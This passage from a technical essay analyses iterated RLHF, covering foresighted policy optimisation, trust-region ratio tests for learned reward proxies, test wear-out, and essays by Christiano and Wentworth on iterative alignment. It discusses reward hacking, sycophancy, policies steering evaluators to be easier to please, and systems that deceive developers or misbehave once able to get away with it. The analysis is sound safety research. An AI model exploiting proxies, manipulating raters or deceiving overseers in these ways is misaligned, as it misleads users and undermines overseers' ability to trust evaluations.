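The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which the paper calls parameter steering, measures how changing the policy's outputs would change the re-fitted reward model and, through it, the policy's score. Standard iterated RLHF omits this second term.

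Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the second term with influence functions, which measure how the fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. The full gradient then equals an ordinary policy gradient for a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

Here 𝓘(x,y) is the influence of reply y to prompt x on the reward model's parameters, and ḡ is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy's average score fastest. The added term is positive if training on this reply would raise the scores of the policy's replies in general.

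The exact term requires inverting a huge matrix, so the paper approximates it by asking how one gradient step on a reply changes the score of that same reply. With squared error and a true value U, this gives

$$\tilde r\approx r-\kappa\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\varphi r\|^2,$$

where κ sets the strength of the correction. Overrated replies lose score and underrated ones gain. In the earlier toy case, the good answer A has a proxy score and a true value of 1, and the worthless outputs X and Y have proxy scores of 3 and 4. If the squared gradient norm is 1, then κ = 0.5 lowers X to 1.5 and Y to 2, which still beat A. Above κ = 0.75, A comes first. At κ = 1 the corrected score is simply the true value U, so part of the correction's strength comes from telling the policy the answer.

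The paper calls the training method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). It calls the standard method's failure alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits blind spots in the reward model, and re-fitting that model on the resulting outputs reinforces the errors. Changing the KL penalty's anchor from the original policy to the latest one does not restore the missing term, because the steering gradient is the same in both cases.

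The clearest proof concerns a linear reward model, which scores an output vector y as w·y, and a policy that always gives its best response under a penalty on the length of y. That response points in the same direction as w, and re-fitting on it changes only the length of w, so the policy stays on the line set by the initial reward model. If the best output lies 3 units out and 30 degrees off that line, the policy can never get closer to it than 1.5 units, however many accurate labels it collects. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy settles beyond the best point on the line. The result depends on the policy having no randomness, because a policy that sampled varied outputs would reveal the other directions.

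### The 10-dimensional simulation

The main simulation uses a less restrictive reward model, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. An output is a point in 10 dimensions, and its true value is

$$U(y)=10\,\exp\!\big(-0.2\,\|y-y^*\|^2\big),\qquad y^*=(2.5,\,2.5,\,0,\ldots,0).$$

An output at the origin is worth 0.8, and the best output is worth 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on the 50 most recent labelled outputs, five of which are new. The standard policy and the FPO policy both moved towards the best output at first, but the standard policy then drifted away from it, while the FPO policy reached it. This pattern held across five random seeds.

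FPO's correction used the true value U here, while the standard method had access to U only through the reward model. The comparison therefore shows that the correction works when U is available, but it is weaker evidence about settings where labels are scarce.

Two further tests kept standard training but varied the reward model and its data. The collapse largely disappeared when the hidden layers had 256 units instead of 32. Extending the memory from one labelled output to 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping every output from all rounds let the standard method approach the optimum. Wolf and colleagues also found a benefit from pooling. A larger reward model and a full history both make the reward model depend less on the latest policy's outputs. A team with both may therefore need no foresight, at least on a problem this small.

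The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has a single best-fitting reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during one run, and it failed at every one. Their correction, which skips the matrix inversion to save compute, still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverted matrix, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. Since the inverted-matrix formula relies on convexity, this agreement supports the approximation more than the theory.

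### The test on a language model

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight replies of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, the training procedure picked one, and the policy trained to imitate it. The standard method picked the reply with the highest proxy score, while FPO added its correction before picking. The reward model was a DeBERTa network. Only its final layer was trained, on comparisons between the chosen reply and a reference reply.

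The preference oracle was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which preferred replies to which it assigned a higher probability per token. Because the policy started as the same model, this true objective mostly rewarded it for continuing to write what the original would write. An oracle-based correction may therefore have worked partly by pulling the policy back towards the original.

Gauthier and colleagues tested two versions. The oracle-aware version queried the oracle on all eight candidates. The lookahead version estimated the error from how the reward model's predictions had changed in its latest update, on the reasoning that a falling score was probably too high. Its estimate had the right sign in about 93% of cases. In both versions, the oracle still labelled the reward model's training data. After training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared answers to the 817 questions in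 TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle-aware FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The second row is the relevant one in practice, because a team that could check every candidate against the true objective would hardly need a proxy. Its result is weak. If ties count as half a win, the win rate falls to 52.5%. The paper's one-sided test gives p = 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All training used one random seed, so the test covers variation between questions but not between training runs.

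Win rates alone also do not establish that standard training had collapsed. None of these comparisons includes the model before training, so standard training may have improved the model and FPO may have improved it more. The judge was told to penalise confident false statements, which may favour cautious answers. In the published examples, the oracle-aware version declined to say how much of the brain people use and failed to name the United Arab Emirates when asked about a federal state in the Gulf. All three models scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

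The experiment is also small, and it ran on a laptop. The reward model took one optimiser step for each policy step, whereas the theory assumes that it trains nearly to convergence between policy steps. Gauthier and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

### What foresight optimises

With truthful labels there is a good reason to expect foresight to help. Suppose the reward model includes a constant term and its re-fit minimises squared error without regularisation. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to that constant is zero, which means that the average error on the training outputs is zero:

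$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_{\varphi^*}(y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\text{label}(y)\big].$$

The reward model is re-fitted on the policy's own outputs, so the policy's average score after the re-fit equals its average label, even if the reward model is too simple to score individual outputs correctly. A policy trained with full foresight of the re-fit therefore maximises the average label and gains nothing by exploiting the proxy. This equality does not carry over directly to comparison labels, which determine only the differences between scores.

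Whether this is desirable depends on the labels. Suppose the evaluators are those from the previous section, who approve 90% of correct answers and 95% of convincing mistakes, and the reward model has never seen a convincing mistake. It scores the mistake at 0.5 and correct answers at 0.9, so ordinary training steers the policy away from the mistake. With the approximate correction and a squared gradient norm of 1, the mistake's score becomes 0.5 + 0.45κ, which exceeds the correct answers' 0.9 once κ is above 0.89. The correction would then steer the policy toward the mistake before any re-fit had raised the mistake's score. The lookahead version has a similar weakness, because it gives a bonus to replies whose scores are rising, and a convincing mistake's score rises as biased labels come in.

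Gauthier and colleagues describe the foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting, but elsewhere in the paper they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it. The first claim fits when labels reflect the true value, and the second when the policy can influence the labels. Ordinary users' ratings are closer to the second case.

The incentive gets worse if outputs can change the evaluators. In the coin example, the optimal forecaster gave a wrong forecast because this made the outcome easier to predict. A policy trained on its future approval could similarly gain by making its users easier to please, for example by encouraging them to rely on it. Ordinary training within a round gives no direct credit for such effects because it computes the policy's gradient with the reward model held fixed, but adding the steering term does.

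Developers can also add this incentive by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can raise their performance by changing the distribution of their own inputs. A learner that optimises only its immediate result may not use that opportunity. When they added an outer layer of learning that selects for longer-run performance, the system could start to exploit it, even though the stated objective had not changed. An iterated RLHF programme has such an outer layer if the team compares several training set-ups over many rounds and keeps the one with the best user ratings, which may be the one that changed its raters most.

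Their remedy was to rotate learners among environments, so that a learner that causes a shift does not benefit from it. The equivalent in the loop is to have each policy's outputs labelled by people who have not used that policy or its predecessors. This removes the reward for changing how evaluators judge, but it does not address convincing mistakes, which new evaluators would approve just as readily.

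## Deciding whether to accept, shorten or undo a round

The loop in the first section keeps every policy it produces. Numerical optimisers also use trust regions, but they check each step against the true function before keeping it, and use the result to set the size of the next step.

### The ratio test

A classical trust-region algorithm looks for the minimum of a function f. At the current point x, it builds a simple model m, usually a quadratic, that matches f's value and slope there. It finds the step p that minimises the model within a radius Δ, evaluates f at x + p, and computes

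$$\text{ratio}=\frac{f(x)-f(x+p)}{m(0)-m(p)}.$$

The algorithm computes the ratio of the actual improvement to the improvement that the model predicted. The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives the usual thresholds. If the ratio is below 0.25, the algorithm cuts the radius to a quarter of its current size. If the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region, it doubles the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise the radius stays the same. The algorithm keeps the step only if the ratio exceeds a separate threshold, set somewhere from 0 up to 0.25. If not, it stays at x and tries again with the smaller radius.

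The reply-length example from the previous section illustrates the test. A policy writes replies of average length m, and the best length is 3. For a step of length s, a linear reward model fitted at m predicts a gain of (3 − m)s, but the true gain is (3 − m)s − s²/2. Suppose the radius starts at 2.

| Average length | Step tried | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
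| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | Keep the step, same radius |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Reject, cut the radius to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | Keep the step, same radius |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | Keep the step, arrive at 3 |

With the radius fixed at 2 and no test, the average length would swing between 2 and 4 forever.

### When the test guarantees convergence

If the algorithm keeps only steps whose ratio exceeds some positive threshold, the slope of f tends to zero. If it keeps every step that lowers f, the slope comes arbitrarily close to zero but may not stay there. Both theorems in *Trust-Region Methods* assume that f is bounded below, that its slope changes at a limited rate, that the model's curvature stays bounded, and that each step achieves at least a fixed fraction of what a simple downhill step would. The result is a stationary point, where f is flat, and it may be only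 a local minimum.

The proof compares the model's error with its predicted gain as the step gets shorter. Because the model matches f's value and slope at x, its error over a step of length Δ is at most of order Δ², while the predicted gain is of order Δ times the slope. The ratio of actual to predicted gain therefore differs from 1 by at most a constant times Δ divided by the slope. Wherever the slope isn't zero, a short enough step has a ratio near 1, so the radius cannot keep shrinking.

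Engineers needed a version for other kinds of model. An aircraft designer may have an accurate simulation that is too slow to run thousands of times and a crude one that is fast. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, warns that a design that looks better in the cheap model carries no guarantee. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, show that the classical convergence proof carries over to almost any approximation a, provided that at every new point x_k

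$$a_k(x_k)=f(x_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla a_k(x_k)=\nabla f(x_k),$$

and that the approximation's curvature stays bounded. A crude simulation can meet this condition after a correction. The designer computes the factor by which the accurate result exceeds the crude one at x_k, along with the rate at which that factor changes, and multiplies the crude simulation by the resulting linear function. This is a re-fit in the sense used here, repeated at every point.

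Before this work, engineers limited their steps with "move limits" that they set by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for methods that use them. They also give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds, so the lower figure is a convention. *A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) extends the approach to problems where nobody can compute derivatives of f, which is closer to the situation with human judgements. It builds surrogates and heuristics into a trust-region algorithm while retaining convergence to stationary points.

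The slope condition is the one a reward model is likely to break. If labellers slightly dislike length, so that the fitted slope in the example is 2 − m instead of 3 − m, the loop stops at an average length of 2. No step fails before then, because the actual gains exceed the predicted ones. The ratio therefore stays above 1 and does not show that longer replies would be better.

The value condition is that the current policy's outputs have an average proxy score equal to their average true value. As the previous section showed, a squared-error re-fit with a constant term achieves this on the labelled outputs if the labels are right. The slope condition is harder to meet. If training shifts the policy slightly towards outputs with some property h, the average score changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the score with h. The proxy's errors must therefore be uncorrelated with every property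 that training could favour. A squared-error re-fit of a linear reward model guarantees this, on its own training data, only for the features the model uses. If the model has no feature for flattery, its errors may still be correlated with flattery after any number of re-fits.

### Policy methods that skip the test

Reinforcement-learning methods with a KL cap usually keep the cap fixed, as TRPO does. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extends TRPO's update with limits on costs, such as the damage a robot does to its surroundings. Checking directly whether a candidate policy respects those limits would require estimating its costs from another policy's data, which is hard, so the method replaces both the return and the costs with surrogates computed from the current policy's samples.

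Achiam's earlier limit on how far one step can lower the return still holds, but the update doesn't compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. Adding this check would help little in RLHF if the actual gain were measured with the same reward model, because a policy that had learned to exploit that model would pass.

### A ratio test for a learned proxy

To adapt the test, a team first computes a round's predicted gain, which is the average score that round's proxy gives the new policy's outputs minus the average it gives the old policy's outputs on the same prompts. To measure the actual gain, judges who did not label the training data compare the two policies' outputs on held-out prompts, and their judgements never enter training. The team converts the new policy's win rate w into a score difference, log(w/(1 − w)), as under the Bradley–Terry model. If the proxy predicted a gain of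 0.4 points, the new policy should win about 60% of comparisons. If it wins 55%, the actual gain is about 0.2 points, and the ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.5. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that the score gap is the same in every pair.

The toy case with exploits X and Y would have failed this test in its first round, when the average proxy score rose by 0.17 but the true average fell by 0.08, a ratio of about −0.45. The team would then have gone back to the original policy with a re-fitted proxy, which worked better in that example than continuing.

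The team has to estimate the gain from a sample, unlike an optimiser that evaluates f exactly. With n comparisons near a 50% win rate, the standard error of the score difference is about 2/√n, so 1,600 comparisons give 0.05. If the predicted gain is 0.4, the ratio of measured to predicted gain then has an error of about 0.13, just small enough to tell a good round from a bad one. A round with a predicted gain of 0.1 needs 25,600 comparisons for the same precision in the ratio. Since the proxy gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, halving the KL limit doubles the number of comparisons each test needs.

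Short steps are safer but harder to check. A team can test the policy every tenth round against the one from ten rounds earlier, but if the test fails, it must discard up to ten rounds of work.

Three measurements that take less work help explain a falling ratio. The first is to score the new outputs with both the old proxy and the re-fitted one. In the toy case, the policy after round 1 averages 1.19 under the old proxy and 0.91 under a proxy corrected for both exploits. The difference of 0.28 is the overestimate that the re-fit removed, and the outputs whose scores drop most are the exploits. If the two proxies agree, either there was no exploit or the re-fit missed it.

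The KL divergence from the original policy is also worth logging. If it approaches k²δ after k rounds of δ nats each, every round has moved the policy in the same direction. This may be a real improvement that takes many steps, but a persistent error in the proxy would have the same effect.

The team also has to audit the labels by checking a sample of them against better evidence than the labellers had, for example from more time, expert reviewers or known outcomes. In the earlier example of evaluators who approved convincing mistakes, an audit of 100 approved answers would have found about one wrong answer after the first round and about eight after the fifth.

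Every 300 training steps, Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores on 2,000 unseen instructions, because averages can hide problems among the highest-scoring outputs. A team with few labels could use some of them on the outputs with the highest proxy scores.

### Two invented runs

The next two tables use made-up numbers. In both runs the team limits each round to 0.1 nats, re-fits the proxy after every round, and asks independent judges for 1,600 comparisons between the new policy and the previous one. "Gain after re-fit" is the round's gain recomputed with the re-fitted proxy.

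Run A:

| Round | Predicted gain | Gain after re-fit | Judges' gain | Ratio | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Run B:

| Round | Predicted gain | Gain after re-fit | Judges' gain | Ratio | KL from original (nats) |
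|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.08 | −0.16 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 2.3 |

By the judges' count, run A gained 1.35 points and run B gained only 0.36, down from a peak of 0.69 in round 3. Run B looks better on the proxy scores alone, because its predicted gains grow every round and add up to 2.33 points, against 1.69 for run A.

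Run A's gains are shrinking, as gains usually do, but the ratio is steady. The re-fitted proxy lowers each prediction, bringing it close to the judges' assessments, so the labels are informative. The rule would allow longer steps after the first four rounds, but each ratio is uncertain by at least 0.13, so a cautious team would leave the limit unchanged.

Applying the usual thresholds to run B would shorten the step after round 3 and reject round 4. KL grows with the square of the distance, so cutting a step to a quarter of its length means dividing the KL limit by 16. The limit for the next round would then be about 0.006 nats, and testing that round as precisely as before would take 25,600 comparisons.

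A shorter step probably wouldn't help in run B. If the proxy has the right slope and is wrong only further from the starting point, the ratio returns to 1 as the step shrinks. If the slope itself is wrong, the ratio tends to the true slope divided by the proxy's slope, however short the step. The old and re-fitted proxies agree with each other and disagree with the judges, so either the outputs that the judges reject must have good training labels, or the re-fit is too insensitive to its new labels. Either way, the team should go back to the policy from round 3 and fix the labels or the reward model before taking another step of any size. Alexandrov and colleagues make the same point about engineering models. A classical optimiser can respond to a bad ratio only by shrinking the region, but a designer with several models can also switch to a more accurate one.

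### How a held-out test wears out

The team doesn't train on the judges' comparisons, but it uses them as a test to decide whether to keep or reject a policy. Each decision makes the surviving policy depend a little more on that particular test.

Part of the measured gain is luck. Suppose the team trains ten candidates each round, none of them better than the last policy, and keeps the one that does best in 1,600 comparisons. The standard error is 0.05 points, and the largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the winner appears to gain 0.08 points on average. After five such rounds, the measured gains add up to about 0.38 points with no real improvement.

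Re-using the same prompts makes matters worse. Suppose the team learns only whether each round passed. After k rounds there are at most 2ᵏ different policies it could have tested, one for each sequence of answers. For any single policy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the win rate on n random prompts is off by more than t to 2exp(−2nt²). The chance that any of the possible policies gets a misleading result is therefore at most 2ᵏ times as large, and keeping it below 5% takes

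$$n\ \ge\ \frac{k\ln 2+\ln 40}{2t^2}$$

prompts. For an error of at most 5 percentage points, that is about 1,400 prompts for five rounds and 7,700 for fifty. If the team sees exact win rates, the test wears out much faster. A win rate on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits of information instead of 1, so five exact scores can do as much damage as fifty pass-or-fail answers. The bound allows for a team that reacts to the answers in the worst possible way, so real tests probably last longer.

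A test can also select for exploits that it fails to detect. Suppose sound policies pass 90% of the time and exploiting policies pass 10% of the time. If one candidate in five exploits the proxy, fewer than 3% of those that pass are exploiting it. But if long optimisation has raised the share of exploiting candidates to 90%, half of those that pass are exploiting it. The test's error rates haven't changed, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a policy is sound. A team that responds to each failure by adjusting the training until a run passes is moving towards this situation.

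Using new prompts in each round keeps the test from becoming less reliable through re-use, but it requires more labels. If the team does re-use some prompts, it can limit the harm with a second test that it uses only before a release and then retires. Neither measure helps if every verdict comes from the same judges and they share a blind spot, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### Steps that cannot be undone

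When a numerical optimiser rejects a step, it returns to x and loses only one evaluation of f. A team can likewise reverse an update to a policy that has only produced test outputs, but once the public has used the policy, restoring the old weights does not undo the effects of the new ones. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, but by then people had already had conversations with the model.

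How much this matters depends on the stakes of individual decisions. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that what counts is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. He argues that repeated retraining on a good objective is then enough. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the team retrains it on the new cases before the losses add up, so nobody has to foresee the difficult ones.

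He also gives a formal version. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at time t and behaves well ever after. Write y_t for the actual output and y*_t for the output of a well-aligned system. Acting well from time t + 1 onwards is worth exactly U_t(y_t), so the total shortfall splits into one-step losses:

$$\text{shortfall}=\sum_{t}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

For convex losses, online gradient descent keeps the total loss over T decisions to the order of DK√T. D is the most that one decision can change the total, and K is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given decision. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

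In a loop with weekly rounds, one can treat each week's policy as a single decision with K = 1, so that D is the most damage one week's policy can do. Ignoring constants, the bound after a year is √52 ≈ 7.2 times D, or 14% of the damage from 52 worst-case weeks. After four years, the bound is about 7% of the worst-case total. This loss is modest if one bad week does little damage relative to the system's value, but the bound offers no protection if one bad week can ruin the enterprise.

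The argument assumes a perfect objective, because Christiano wants to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a system reliable. It therefore does not show that re-fitting finds a good objective. It also assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for the best model that training can find, but his argument for this is heuristic. He also warns that low stakes are not the same as safety. If people cannot understand what the systems are doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of individually minor changes. An error in the labels builds up in the same way under a moving anchor.

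Christiano roughly divides the alignment problem into low stakes and catastrophes, and says he does not quite know how to formulate the catastrophe part. The difficulty arises even with a KL limit of 0.02 nats per round, which, as an earlier section showed, lets a behaviour grow from one output in a million to about 0.3% in a single round. In a service that answers 10 million requests a week, that is a rise from about 10 cases a week to about 30,000. The next re-fit can deal with a behaviour such as padding replies, but it comes too late for one that does lasting damage the first time it occurs.

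Random sampling before release cannot close this gap. If 1,000 test outputs contain no harmful case, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To keep the chance of any harmful case in a week's 10 million outputs below 1%, the rate would have to be below one in a billion, and confirming that would take about 3 billion clean samples. The team therefore has to search for harmful cases, as adversarial training does by looking for inputs that make the system fail. Christiano expects work on the low-stakes problem to help with this, because a search for failures requires specifying what counts as a failure.

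Explicit cost limits have a similar weakness. The constraint in *Constrained Policy Optimization* applies to the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it while doing something terrible once in a million times, unless the cost function gives that event an enormous weight. The cost function can also include only events that someone has thought of.

Releasing a new policy in stages reduces D directly. If the service gives the new policy 1% of its traffic for a day, it produces about 14,000 outputs instead of 10 million, and a behaviour with a 0.3% share appears about 43 times before anyone decides whether to continue. This works against harms that take many repetitions to occur, but does little against those that a single output can cause or that nobody notices within the day.

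### When trial and error does not reveal the problem

The ratio test assumes that someone can measure the actual gain. John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that this assumption fails in the cases that matter most for AI risk. He thinks humanity probably survives if people can see the problems and iterate on them, so researchers who want to improve the odds should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails.

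Iterative design can fail in two familiar ways: capabilities jump suddenly, so the first attempt has to succeed, or a system behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth spends most of the essay on more ordinary failures. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors. The dashboard improves, and the software fails silently. He thinks RLHF has the same effect, because training on human judgements selects for mistakes that the judges overlook. He calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

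In run B the judges could still see the problem. If they had shared the labellers' blind spot, the judges' gain would have matched the predicted gain, and the table would have looked like run A's. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made evaluators approve more wrong answers, supports Wentworth's mechanism. But the researchers detected the effect by comparing the evaluators' verdicts with known answers, so an audit that relies on better evidence can still find problems that training on approval makes harder for the approvers to see. Wentworth's objection is strongest where no such evidence exists.

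Other failures come from asking the wrong question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but doesn't think to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb. Every test of the generator would give a ratio near 1, because the tests measure power output. Leaded petrol also worked in the laboratory, and its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use. With that kind of delay, a weekly loop would go through hundreds of rounds before the first relevant label arrived, which corresponds to a very large K in Christiano's bound.

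Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and civilisation has survived. He replies that the hidden problems stayed survivable because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out humanity. This explains why past failures were not fatal, but it does not establish how often hidden problems in AI systems would be fatal.

Another reply is that how well iteration works is usually a matter of degree. Fields differ in how quickly and accurately they get feedback, and researchers can often recast a problem so that they can test part of it. The 43 early cases in a staged release, for example, let them test on a small scale what could be a disaster at full scale. If feedback is a matter of degree, improving it may be a better use of effort than looking for methods that don't need it. Wentworth could accept this for most problems but still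 point to those that cannot appear at small scale, such as a system that misbehaves only once it has enough power to get away with it.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives a reason to expect more from iteration, though it is not a reply to Wentworth. If future systems are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers can develop and test safety techniques on current models, and the lessons carry over. The essay also concludes that approaches which show no sign of working on current models are unlikely to work later. The disagreement between the two views depends on whether dangerous failures first appear in a weaker form, in systems that people can still correct.

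A reader's comment under Christiano's essay goes further, arguing that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem and that the scenarios people still worry about involve abrupt and irreversible change. The RLHF experiments do not support the first claim, since Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds, even with error-free labels. The second claim is more plausible. Repeated re-estimation can correct mistakes that people notice in time and can tolerate once, but other mistakes need a different safeguard before deployment.
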